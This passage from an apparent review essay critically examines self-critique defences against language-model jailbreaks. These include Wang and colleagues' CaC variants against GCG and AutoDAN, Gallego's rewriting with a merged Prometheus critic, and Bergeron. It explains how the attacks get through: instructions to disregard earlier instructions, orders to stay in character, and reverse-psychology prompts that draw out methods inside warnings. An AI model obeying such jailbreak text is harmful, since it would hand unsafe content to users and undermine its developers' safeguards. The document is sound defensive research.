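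The accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for the self-checks on jailbreaks, close to 100%, is somewhat doubtful because the attacks on Vicuna succeeded at least 90% of the time. A critic that flagged every answer would therefore have been right at least 90% of the time.

The method has three variants, which differ in what the model reads just before it writes the final answer. With M for the model, x for the prompt, y for the first answer and c for the critique, and leaving out the checking question, they are:

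- **CaC-self:** y′ = M(x, y, c, x). The software sends the original prompt again, and the model answers it a second time.
- **CaC-diverse:** y′ = M(x₁, y₁, c₁, x₂, y₂, c₂, x₃, y₃, c₃, x). The software puts stored conversations about three other harmful requests, each with its self-check, in front of the new prompt.
- **CaC-self-instruct:** y′ = M(x, y, c, an instruction to refine). The software does not repeat the prompt, but tells the model to refine its earlier answer in the light of its own examination.

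CaC-diverse is hardly self-critique, because the model writes only one answer to the current prompt and never checks it. If the stored answers are refusals, as in the printed example, the model's input is much like that in In-Context Defense, which also includes sample refusals.

### Results against GCG and AutoDAN

The 100 test requests came from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Wang and colleagues used GCG in its individual form, which searches for a new string of characters for each request, and its transfer form, which reuses a string from an earlier search. Their basic test of success was the keyword rule from the original GCG work. The table gives Vicuna's ASR, with the residual failure rate in brackets.

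| Defence | GCG, individual | GCG, transfer | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| Self-Reminder | 94% (0.99) | 59% (0.66) | 88% (0.97) |
| In-Context Defense | 4% (0.04) | 17% (0.19) | 86% (0.95) |
| CaC-self | 2% (0.02) | 0% (0.00) | 88% (0.97) |
| CaC-diverse | 2% (0.02) | 0% (0.00) | 80% (0.88) |
| CaC-self-instruct | 1% (0.01) | 0% (0.00) | 29% (0.32) |

With CaC-self, about one in 50 of the successful individual GCG attacks still worked, compared with about 29 in 30 for AutoDAN. Each percentage point is one request, so AutoDAN's fall from 91% to 88% is three requests. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, on the grounds that the differences are often large, but this one is small enough to be chance. The 29% for CaC-self-instruct is clearly a real improvement, though with 100 requests the true figure could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%.

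The paper's main table contains only the last of these rows, under the plain name CaC. The 88% and 80% appear in an appendix. Someone who reads only the main text will learn that self-correction cut AutoDAN's ASR from 91% to 29%, but not that the basic loop failed or that the researchers changed the final instruction specifically to deal with this kind of attack. Because they made the change for this kind of attack, the 29% is not an independent test of it.

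Huang and colleagues object that a better first prompt might do as well as self-correction, and the results here partly support them. In-Context Defense, which uses one pass and no critique, cut the success rate of individual GCG from 95% to 4%, within two requests of CaC-self, so most of that reduction evidently doesn't require self-critique. Neither defence did much against AutoDAN. They differed clearly only on transfer GCG, which succeeded 17% of the time against In-Context Defense and 0% against CaC-self.

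GCG may be fragile because its search tunes the characters to work in one context, usually the start of a conversation, and they may lose their effect when several messages come before them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-Reminder also changes the text around the prompt, and individual GCG still succeeded 94% of the time against it.

Llama 2 started from much lower ASRs of 38%, 41% and 12% for the three attacks. All the CaC variants brought these to zero except CaC-diverse, which left individual GCG at 2%, though the paper's breakdown by number of rounds gives 0% for the same case. Self-Reminder and In-Context Defense also reached zero on all three attacks, so the Llama 2 results cannot show whether the critique added anything. Wang and colleagues credit the result to Llama 2 being the more powerful model, but its safety training seems at least as likely a reason, since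 a simple reminder was enough.

More rounds made little difference. Against individual GCG on Vicuna, 4% of attacks still succeeded after one round of CaC-self, and 2% after two or three. Wang and colleagues noticed that later self-checks mostly agreed with earlier ones and so added no new information. The levelling-off resembles the plateau in Kim and Cho's results, although four surviving attacks are too few to say much about the pattern.

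### Why AutoDAN survived the critique

Wang and colleagues say CaC-self fails against AutoDAN because it sends the whole prompt again after the critique. AutoDAN's long prompts can include an order to disregard all earlier instructions. At the start of a conversation, the model has little to disregard. When the prompt is repeated, the order also covers the critique, and the attacker's instructions are the last thing the model reads before it writes.

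The result for CaC-self-instruct supports them. This variant replaces the repeated attack with an instruction from the defence, and AutoDAN's ASR drops from 88% to 29%. But that involves two changes, removing the attack from the end of the context and adding an explicit order to refine the answer. Repeating the prompt and then adding the order would show how much each contributed. What the researchers ran is also somewhat unclear, because the reported running time for CaC-self-instruct is barely longer than for a single answer, and three generations should take much longer. They mention that this variant can be combined with stored conversations, so the version they timed may have used those too.

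In Ding and colleagues' test of self-examination, Gemma 2 caught nearly all of AutoDAN's harmful answers. Such answers seem easy to recognise, at least for Gemma 2, so CaC-self probably failed in the regeneration step, with r in the earlier formula close to 1 even though the critiques were mostly right.

If the accuracy of Vicuna's self-checks on AutoDAN answers was close to the overall figure, replacing each flagged answer with a stock refusal would have cut the ASR from 91% to a few per cent without generating a second answer. But the self-check uses a leading question, and a model that calls its own refusals harmful would presumably flag many harmless answers too. Wang and colleagues report no results for harmless requests.

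Kim and Cho's failures also arose mostly in the rewriting step, so they put the jailbreak in quotation marks. CaC-self-instruct instead avoids repeating the jailbreak, but neither approach removes it. In CaC-self-instruct, the jailbreak remains at the start of the conversation, which may be why nearly a third of the successful AutoDAN attacks still work.

### The theory of critiques as rewards

The jailbreak experiment applied Wang and colleagues' proof that a transformer can learn from marked answers in its context. Researchers call learning from examples in the prompt in-context learning. For instance, a model that sees ten English words with their French translations will usually translate an eleventh. The examples are usually all correct, but the proof also covers examples that may be wrong.

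They simplified the problem by replacing language with vectors, which are lists of numbers. The query x is a vector scaled to length 1, and the right answer is an unknown linear function of x. The context contains several attempts at the answer, y₁, y₂ and so on, each with a number called a reward that represents the critique. A matrix W represents the model's current estimate of the function, so its current guess at the answer is Wx.

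Suppose there are two attempts and y₁ has the higher reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for training on comparisons, gives the probability of preferring y₁ as

P = exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²)]

where ‖Wx − y₁‖ is the distance from the current guess to y₁. The closer the guess is to the better attempt, compared with the worse one, the higher P is. Ordinary training would raise P by gradient descent, which means changing W by a small step in the direction that helps most. For two attempts, the algebra reduces to a simple rule. One step changes the guess by

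2η × (1 − P) × (y₁ − y₂)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The guess moves towards the better attempt and away from the worse one, and it moves furthest when it was most wrong.

For example, let the guess be 0, the better attempt 1 and the worse attempt −1. The guess is equally far from both, so P = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the change is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, and the new guess is 0.2. If the critic had ranked the two attempts the wrong way round, the same calculation would have moved the guess to −0.2, away from the better attempt.

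Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer can make this step by reading the context. Each attention head in a transformer layer takes a weighted average of the material in the context, and two heads are enough for this step. One head puts all its weight on y₁, the attempt with the highest reward. The other averages the attempts, giving more weight to those near the current guess. The difference between the two results gives the gradient step. The layer's own weights stay fixed, but it shifts the numbers representing the attempts, which has the same effect on P as changing W.

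Ranking more than two attempts takes more layers. Each layer processes the best remaining attempt, then masks it so that the next layer can find the next best. This method needs N − 1 layers, with three heads each, to rank N attempts.

The researchers also trained small transformers on random problems of this kind, with up to 20 attempts in the context. The models' errors shrank with more attempts, and by about 14 attempts they were slightly smaller than those of explicit gradient descent. Replacing some of the rewards with random numbers made the errors much larger. Models with only five layers or a single head did badly, and using more than three heads brought no real benefit, as expected from the proof.

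### What the proof says about real models

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text produces them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raised this objection to earlier results, including *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), whose construction Wang and colleagues extended. In that construction, a single simplified attention layer carries out one step of gradient descent on a linear problem. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, two of the layer's weight matrices would have to be more than 99.99% zeros, and Shen and colleagues found that the real matrices have far fewer.

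They also pointed out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas a language model's predictions depend on the order. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. Wang and colleagues partly address the point about order with an extension to models that read only from left to right, in which the step for each attempt depends on the ones before it. But they too built their matrices by hand, mostly out of zeros, and they trained their small transformers on the same task the theorem describes.

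Later theory has become more general without closing this gap. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that adding context to a simplified transformer block has the same effect on its output as changing its weights in a particular way. The weights don't actually change, and the equivalent change need not be an improvement. A jailbreak is also context, so on this view it too acts like temporary retraining. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) brings the result closer to real architectures but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied answers with scores attached, as Wang and colleagues did, and linked them to a reinforcement learning method, but the correspondence is again exact only under simplifying conditions.

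Even if deployed models worked as Wang and colleagues' theorem describes, they might not resist a jailbreak. The query x in the theorem is a fixed list of numbers and cannot change how the layer uses the rewards, which is what an AutoDAN prompt is meant to do. The explanation for why AutoDAN defeats CaC-self comes from reading the prompt, although Wang and colleagues write as if it came from their theory. The mathematics includes nothing that represents an instruction to ignore the critique.

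The theorem also requires a better attempt for the model to move towards. After one round against a jailbreak, the only answer in the context is harmful. The formal setup treats the model's starting guess as another attempt and gives it the lowest reward, so the gradient step, taken literally, would move the model towards the harmful answer. Vicuna's refusals after a critique must therefore depend partly on what it had already learned about refusing, which the theorem does not cover.

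Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer an account that fits this better. They tested six language models on four moral judgement tasks and found that instructions to self-correct shift the models' internal representations in consistent directions. Adding the same shift directly, without the instruction, could change behaviour even more than the instruction did. If a critique works this way, it can succeed without identifying a better answer, provided it shifts the representations far enough. A jailbreak that arrives after the critique might then reverse the shift, although Lee and colleagues did not study jailbreaks.

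### Testing the critic on social bias

The theory predicts that correction is only as good as the critic. This is easier to test on multiple-choice questions than on jailbreaks, because every question has a known right answer. Wang and colleagues used BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. In one, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The options are the grandson, the grandfather and "unknown", which is correct unless the question includes details that settle the matter.

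On 500 questions from each category, one round of self-correction improved both Vicuna and Llama 2 in most categories. Llama 2 got slightly worse on questions about physical appearance. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 assess Vicuna's self-checks on 100 questions per category. Self-correction helped more in categories where the checks were more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant.

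This correlation could arise simply because some categories are easier in every way, so the researchers also controlled the critic's accuracy directly. They used the answer key to write correct critiques, then replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them with wrong ones. The results worsened almost linearly as the share of wrong critiques rose. This is good evidence that critic accuracy causes the improvement, at least for questions of this type.

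Accurate critiques kept helping for up to three rounds, whereas the model's own critiques stopped helping after about one. Part of the advantage may come from the multiple-choice format. With three options and an accurate critic, a model that never repeats a rejected answer must be right by its third attempt, even if it is guessing. A jailbroken model can't eliminate harmful answers this way, because there are endless ways to write one.

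Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, also found that performance settles at a stable level over repeated rounds. They count this as a strength of the method. For a defence, the level matters more than the stability, because if attacks still get through once performance has settled, further rounds will not help.

Accurate critiques help only if the model can act on them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve even when its critiques were correct. Other researchers have found very different minimum sizes for self-correction. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) reported a minimum of 22 billion parameters. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested seven models with between 355 million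 and 70 billion parameters and found improvements from 3.8 billion upwards, while a model with 1 billion got worse. Both studies instructed the model to avoid bias, without necessarily having it criticise a finished answer, so they test a somewhat easier skill.

Size is unlikely to be the only factor. Microsoft's Phi-3, the 3.8-billion-parameter model, beat every Llama 2 model on BBQ, even the one with 70 billion, and Liu, Xue and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. The models they compared came from several developers, so the 3.8 billion threshold partly reflects differences in training. Vicuna and Llama 2 7B are about the same size and both above the threshold, yet AutoDAN succeeded against CaC-self on 88% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2 7B.

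The critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which a model's own prompted feedback led to successful correction, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. Catching harmful text may be such a task, but a jailbreak prompt, unlike a bias question, is written to work against the correction.

Liu, Xue and colleagues tried something similar by reversing their instruction and telling the models to give a biased answer. The Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters became more biased on every task. The other models' results varied by task, and none resisted the instruction consistently. A model that corrects itself because it follows instructions well may follow an attacker's instructions just as readily, especially if they come last, as in CaC-self.

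## Response Rewriting and Bergeron, which test a stronger or separate critic

In Kim and Cho's and Wang and colleagues' tests, the models criticised their own answers. A different language model can write the critique instead. *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Gallego, 2024) tested a critic trained to judge other models' answers. *Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a second model to check both the prompt and the answer.

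Wang and colleagues' bias tests suggested that a better critic should help. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in small models.

### Rewriting every answer

Gallego calls the basic loop Response Rewriting. After the model answers the jailbreak, the software prompts it to "identify specific ways in which your previous answer is harmful, unethical or illegal". It then prompts the model to rewrite the answer without such content, using this critique. The jailbreak stays in the context throughout. The loop has no gate, so the model criticises and rewrites every answer, including refusals.

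Gallego compared three versions:

- **Plain:** the model under attack writes the first answer, the critique and the rewrite.
- **External critic:** a separate, specially trained model writes the critique, and the original model does the rest.
- **Merged:** Gallego averages the weights of the original model and the critic, and the resulting single model does everything.

The critic was Prometheus 2, an open model for grading text. Its developers describe it in prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0* as a version of Mistral-Instruct fine-tuned on 100,000 items of feedback on single answers and 200,000 on pairs of answers. To grade a single answer, it normally also receives a reference answer and a rubric that explains each score from 1 to 5. Gallego's critique instruction includes neither, so the critic's task was apparently less precisely specified than the one it was trained for.

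The test combined harmful requests from AdvBench with jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from internet forums. The models were Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified each answer together with its prompt. The table gives the ASR, with the residual failure rate in brackets.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
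|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Plain loop | 0.79 (0.87) | 0.10 (0.14) |
| Loop with external critic | 0.54 (0.59) | 0.04 (0.06) |
| Merged model, no loop | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Merged model with loop | 0.21 (0.24) | 0.00 (0.00) |

The plain loop stopped about six in seven of the successful attacks on Mixtral, but only about one in eight of those on Mistral. The instructions, attacks and judge were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Mixtral is larger and scores much better on general tests, which fits the survey's remark about small models.

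The external critic gives the clearest evidence about the effect of critique quality, because the model writing the responses stays the same. On Mistral, better critiques cut the ASR from 0.79 to 0.54. More than half of the previously successful attacks still worked, either because the critiques weren't good enough or because Mistral didn't act on them. We can't tell which, because Gallego did not grade the critiques.

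*ToolRM* (2025) made a similar comparison on a harmless task, in which a small model had to call software tools correctly. Revising with a trained critic's feedback raised accuracy by 11.4 points over using no critic, but by only 2.0 points over using the same critic before its training, so most of the gain came from having a competent critic. Gallego did not test an ordinary model of similar quality as the external critic, so some of the improvement on Mistral may not be due to training in judgement.

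One of Gallego's examples shows how a rewrite can fail. The jailbreak prompt tells the model to play an unfiltered character and write a program that breaks into a government database. Mixtral's rewrite declines to write the program but then describes how an attacker could work through a list of common passwords, and Llama Guard 2 labelled it unsafe. The merged model's rewrite suggests ethical hacking courses and bug bounty programmes, and Llama Guard 2 labelled it safe.

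Mixtral's rewrite contains little that a newspaper reader wouldn't know, and a human might have judged it safe. Llama Guard can also miss unsafe answers. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) reports that it missed many that another judge, trained on a wide range of jailbreaks, caught. Gallego reports no second judge or human check, so the 0.00 for merged Mixtral may be too low.

### What the merged model gained, and from where

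Merging two models means taking a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = α × model's weight + (1 − α) × critic's weight

Gallego set α to 0.5. Merging can work only if the two models have the same architecture, and it tends to work when both are derived from the same earlier model, so that corresponding weights have similar functions. The merged model takes up no more memory than the original, whereas an external critic requires keeping two models loaded or swapping between them.

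Gallego writes that the merged models are more robust even without the rewriting loop. The results support this only weakly for Mistral, where the ASR fell from 0.91 to 0.88, and contradict it for Mixtral, where it rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The paper does not state the number of test prompts. With 100, a nine-point gap could easily be chance, and with 500 it probably would not be. Either way, the figures do not show that merging alone is a defence, since the benefit appeared only when the merged model also criticised and rewrote its answers.

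For Mistral, part of that benefit may have come from a newer version of the model. The hosting company Featherless lists the merged model, *Merge-Mistral-Prometheus-7B* (2024), as equal parts Prometheus 2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.1. However, the developers' model card for Prometheus, from prometheus-eval, links to version 0.2 as its starting point. The merge therefore combined version 0.1 with a model built on version 0.2.

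The scores on general tests fit this explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, merging raised Mistral's score from 14.25 to 35.41. This is strange, because the critic was trained to grade essays and chat. Mixtral's score hardly moved, from 61.11 to 62.24. Gallego reasonably takes the scores as evidence that merging does no damage, but they also suggest that the merged Mistral was a more capable model, and so perhaps better at rewriting. Averaging version 0.1 with plain version 0.2 instead of Prometheus would have tested this. The external critic has the same problem because it also descended from the newer release.

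Mixtral is the cleaner case because the two merged models apparently share a starting point. The Hugging Face page for *Merge-Mixtral-Prometheus-8x7B* lists version 0.1 of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the matching Prometheus model, again in equal parts. The loop's ASR fell from 0.10 without merging to 0.00 with it, but the external critic had already reduced it to 0.04. Merging may well help, but there was little left to improve on this model.

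Another missing test is running Prometheus alone. If the critic can answer, criticise and rewrite, it might do as well as the merged model, and merging would then only preserve the original model's other skills.

Gallego checked whether the critic had seen the test material during training. Gallego used a separate model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the prompts were. The check compared AdvBench with the critic's training prompts whose rubrics mentioned words such as "harmful" or "illegal". The most similar pair across the two sets scored 0.62, while the most similar pairs within each set scored 0.95 or 0.96. In the pair that scored 0.62, one person wants help moderating hate speech in a chat group and the other wants a bot to spread it.

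This makes it unlikely that the critic had memorised the test requests. But the critic did have safety training, since Gallego found the prompts for the comparison by searching for rubrics about harm. Prometheus had already learned to mark down harmful answers, and merging transferred some of that training to the model under attack.

Whether the merged version counts as training-free depends on the definition. Merging is only arithmetic on existing weights, with no new data or training run. But it changes every weight in the model and needs a critic that someone else has trained from a closely related model. Customers who only rent access to a model can't do it. The external critic leaves the original weights unchanged and is training-free in the same limited sense as Kim and Cho's loop. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024)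 used merging to supplement training, combining a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to keep the safety that fine-tuning tends to erode.

### Why the loop failed on Mistral and worked on Zephyr

Zephyr-7B-beta, which Kim and Cho used, and Mistral-7B-Instruct are fine-tunes of the same base model. After one plain-text round, about 7% of the attacks that had succeeded against Zephyr still worked, compared with 87% for Mistral. The two experiments differ in at least five ways, and no test has separated the effects of these differences.

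The gate can't explain much of the difference in results. Kim and Cho rewrote only the answers that their cost model flagged, while Gallego rewrote everything, which could have turned some safe answers into unsafe ones. But only 9% of Mistral's first answers were safe. Even if all of them had become unsafe, 0.70 of the final unsafe rate of 0.79 would have come from answers that were unsafe to begin with. At least 77% of Mistral's unsafe answers (0.70 out of 0.91) therefore stayed unsafe after rewriting.

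The judges could explain more of the difference between the Zephyr and Mistral results. Kim and Cho's cost model served as both gate and judge, which would make Zephyr's result look too good. Llama Guard 2 had no part in Gallego's loop, but it was given the jailbreak along with the answer. Including the jailbreak had caused false alarms in Kim and Cho's judge, so it could make Mistral's result look too bad.

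The instructions also differ. Kim and Cho tell the model to refuse first, whereas Gallego tells it to write a new version of the original response that avoids harmful content. Gallego's instruction encourages the model to keep the substance and soften the wording. Mixtral's half-refusal about passwords seems to result from that instruction. Kim and Cho's 128-token limit may also have hidden such rewrites.

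The attacks also differed. Forum jailbreaks often give the model a character to play and order it never to drop the role, which applies to the rewrite as much as to the first answer. Kim and Cho's two role-play templates account for 448 of their 2,623 answers per model, or 17%. If the loop is weak against role-play in particular, the weakness would be visible in Gallego's results but mostly hidden in Kim and Cho's average.

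Finally, the models share a base but were trained differently afterwards. Zephyr's developers trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers, and it may simply be better at following a rewriting instruction.

My own ordering of these would put the rewriting instruction and the judge first, but that is a guess.

The easiest test would be to run Llama Guard 2 over Kim and Cho's saved answers. This would show how much of the gap comes from the judges and would require no new answers. Swapping the two rewriting instructions on one model would take slightly more work.

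### Training the model on its own rewrites

Gallego also used the loop to produce training data, so that the finished model would need no loop. The software ran it on 468 harmful requests with jailbreaks attached and saved each first answer, y, with its rewrite, y′. Gallego then fine-tuned the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For each prompt x, training lowers

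−log σ( β × [ log(p(y′|x) / p₀(y′|x)) − log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before training, σ is the same function as in the cost model's training formula, and β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the rewrite becomes twice as likely and the first answer half as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Training therefore raises the probability of the rewrites relative to the first answers.

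| Model after training | Familiar jailbreak templates | New templates | In-context attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Merged Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The in-context attack puts a sample conversation in the prompt instead of a jailbreak template. Gallego gives no ASR for the untrained models on the last two kinds of attack, so the size of the improvement there is unknown.

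The 0.02 for ordinary Mistral is surprising because Llama Guard 2 rated 79% of that model's rewrites unsafe in the earlier test, so most of its training pairs probably contained two unsafe answers. DPO needs only a consistent difference between the answers, and perhaps the rewrites were at least more hesitant or less in character. Worse, the model may have learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak, or anything at all. Every training prompt was an attack, and Gallego reports no results on harmless requests and no general test scores for the fine-tuned models.

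The result is fast at run time because the model answers once, but the defence is no longer training-free. It is close to Bai and colleagues' method in *Constitutional AI*, but it uses jailbreaks instead of plain harmful requests and includes the rejected answers in the training.

Later researchers have trained the check into the model. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), the model learns from 80,000 examples to plan a short answer and check its safety before replying. Training on as few as 500 examples also worked well. *Reflector* first trains a model on reflections written with a teacher's guidance, then applies reinforcement learning. It reports stopping more than 90% of complex indirect attacks. Unlike Gallego's fine-tuned model, these models still write out a check, which takes time. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) found *Reasoned Safety Alignment* substantially slower than its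 own method.

### Bergeron checks the prompt and then the answer

Pisano and colleagues wanted a defence that needed no training and could surround any chat model. Bergeron has a first model, which answers the user, and a second model, which acts as critic. Both can be copies of the same model. It works as follows:

1. The critic reads the user's prompt and writes a short explanation and a verdict. If it considers the prompt an attack, the software adds the explanation to the prompt as a concern raised by the first model's "conscience".
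2. The first model answers.
3. The critic reads the answer and again writes an explanation and a verdict.
4. If it objects, the software sends the answer and the critique to the first model with an instruction to write a corrected text. The user gets this text without a further check.

The gate searches the critique for "NO CHANGE" or a similar fixed phrase, which signals that the critic accepts the text. If it finds one, the software passes the prompt or answer through unaltered.

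Pisano and colleagues expected the warning to work because a model that begins with a disclaimer is less likely to go on to give harmful detail. A jailbreak makes a disclaimer unlikely, so the critic supplies one. They describe the warning as appended to the prompt, but their printed template puts it first and the user's text last. The jailbreak therefore comes last in the first model's input, the same arrangement that let AutoDAN get past CaC-self.

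The correction in step 4 is better protected because its template takes in only the unsafe answer and the critique. An order to stay in character or to ignore earlier instructions is therefore not in the context unless the answer or the critique repeats it. Neither Kim and Cho's formatting nor CaC-self-instruct removes the jailbreak in this way.

The template also calls the answer "some unsafe text" without telling the model that it wrote the text, while Gallego's instruction refers to "your previous answer". This difference may matter because *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct their own errors despite having the necessary knowledge. The experimenters could influence this failure by shifting the models' internal state towards or away from the one associated with external text. They used errors in mathematics and logic, so it is unclear whether the findings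 extend to harmful answers.

The drawback of leaving out the prompt is that the model no longer knows what the user asked. In one printed example, a jailbreak had Mistral speak as a model trained on extremist websites and asked who had been judged most unfairly in the 1900s. Mistral named Hitler. The corrected response comments on the bias in "the text", as if addressed to an editor. Pisano and colleagues also saw models, mostly small ones, reply only that they had noted the critique.

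The critic's instruction describes adversarial prompts at length, gives two worked examples and asks whether the text is an adversarial prompt. The appendix prints no other instruction for critiques, so the critic apparently gets the same question when it checks answers. A recipe for a poison isn't an attempt to trick a language model, so a critic that applied the question literally would let the recipe through.

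### Results by pair of models

The 96 adversarial prompts came from 15 types of attack, including role-play, translation, simulated computer terminals and GCG suffixes. The researchers wrote 11 of the types themselves. They also wrote 96 ordinary prompts that use the same techniques for harmless ends, such as planning a birthday party instead of a violent revolution. Two members of the team judged the answers by hand and agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.79). They counted an answer as unsafe only if it added harmful content that was not in the prompt.

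| First model | Critic | ASR, no defence | ASR, Bergeron | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 20.5% | 4.5% | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 6% | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | 47.5% | 3% | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | 47.5% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 50.5% | 7% | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 72.5% | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The next table shows how often each critic flagged the prompt, the answer or both. Its last column covers 285 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, which stand in for everyday use.

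| Critic | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 21% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 85% | 95% |

With GPT-3.5 as the first model, the ASR ranged from 3% to 16% depending on the critic. GPT-3.5 did better with itself as critic (6%) than with Mistral (16%), so a separate critic was not always better. Still, a 7-billion-parameter critic cut the ASR of a much larger model by two thirds and raised few false alarms.

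Llama 2 appears to be the best critic, but it hardly distinguished attacks from harmless prompts, so using it is close to attaching a warning to every prompt. The 3% result may therefore be due more to the tailored warning than to the critic's judgement.

*RedDebate* (2025) gives stronger support for outside criticism. Feedback from several different models, combined with a memory of earlier lessons, produced safer answers than self-critique guided by written principles. But debate also turned some safe first answers into unsafe ones, particularly with Llama and Phi models.

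Mistral missed 21% of the attacks as critic, but 29.5% succeeded when it was also the first model, so at least 8.5% of the attacks must have succeeded even though the critic had flagged something. Gallego apparently used the same version of Mistral, and Bergeron's residual failure rate was 0.41, compared with 0.87 for Gallego's plain loop. Leaving the jailbreak out of the correction may have helped, but Bergeron also warns the model beforehand, and the attacks and judges were different.

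Results for individual attack types rest on five to twelve prompts each, so they are very noisy. For prompts seeking personal information, Mistral's ASR rose from 60% to 100% with Bergeron. The critic flagged none of them, so Bergeron changed nothing, and the whole increase came from the randomness of sampling.

Reverse psychology prompts remain a weakness across models, though. They ask how to avoid doing something dangerous, and the model reveals the method in its warnings. An answer full of safety advice doesn't look harmful, even when the advice amounts to instructions. These prompts still succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-4 with Bergeron and 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 with Bergeron. As critics, GPT-4 flagged only 40% of them and GPT-3.5 only 20%.

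### How much of the protection came from regeneration

Pisano and colleagues report that checking the prompt alone was not enough, and that checking answers caught an extra 25% of the attacks. They don't say which models this result covers. They leave testing each check separately to future work, so there is no attack success rate for Bergeron with only one check.

Excluding the tests with Llama 2 as critic, Bergeron called the first model an average of 1.25 times per adversarial prompt. It makes a second call only to correct an answer, so it must have corrected about a quarter of the answers. The critics in the remaining tests flagged between 79% and 95% of the attacks, so most of the flags concerned only the prompt. For roughly three quarters of the attacks, the user received the model's first answer, and any protection came from the warning or from the model's own training.

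Bergeron's results are therefore mainly evidence for checking prompts, and only partly for self-correction. The 25% in the claim about extra attacks may be the same number as the 0.25 extra calls. If so, it includes corrections to answers whose prompts the critic had already flagged, so the second check caught fewer new attacks than the claim implies.

The headline claim is that Bergeron makes models nearly seven times more resistant to attack on average. This figure is presumably the mean ratio of undefended to defended ASR across the six pairs, which is 6.8. The ratios range from 2.5, for Mistral defending itself, to 15.8, for GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 as critic, a combination that would also interfere with most harmless prompts. Without the two pairs that use Llama 2 as critic, the mean is 4.5. Dividing the mean undefended ASR by the mean defended ASR gives 4.3 for all six pairs, so a fourfold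 reduction is a fairer summary.

An independent comparison, *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested seven defences on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 and rated Bergeron the most effective. The others either let too many jailbreaks through or blocked too many harmless prompts. The attacks included 78 published templates and automated methods such as AutoDAN and GCG, a much broader set than Pisano and colleagues had used. But Xu and colleagues thought Bergeron's reliance on language models and fixed instructions made it expensive to run and less reliable.

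## What the extra passes cost in time, and checking during generation

Xu and colleagues criticise Bergeron for the amount of computation it needs, and this criticism applies to some degree to every version of the loop. A language model generates text one token at a time but processes a prompt much faster, because it can handle all the prompt's tokens together. The running time of a defence therefore depends mostly on how much text the model generates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* that both latency and energy use rise with the number of output tokens.

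The steps of the loop also have to run in order, since the critique can't start until the first answer is finished and the new answer can't start until the critique is finished. With enough hardware, a company can generate SmoothLLM's ten answers at the same time, so the user waits little longer than for one.

### A worked example

If a model writes 50 tokens a second, ignoring the time it takes to read, a 400-token answer takes 8 seconds, a 100-token critique takes 2 and a new 400-token answer takes another 8. The whole request takes 10 seconds if the critique finds nothing wrong and 18 if it flags the answer.

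With A for the length of an answer, K for the length of the critique, f for the share of answers flagged and v for the writing speed, the mean time is

(A + K + f × A) / v

If the critique flags 5% of answers, this comes to (400 + 100 + 20) / 50, or 10.4 seconds. The table compares the times, in seconds, for this design and some alternatives.

| Design | Not flagged | Flagged | Mean, 5% flagged |
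|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Critique, rewrite if flagged | 10 | 18 | 10.4 |
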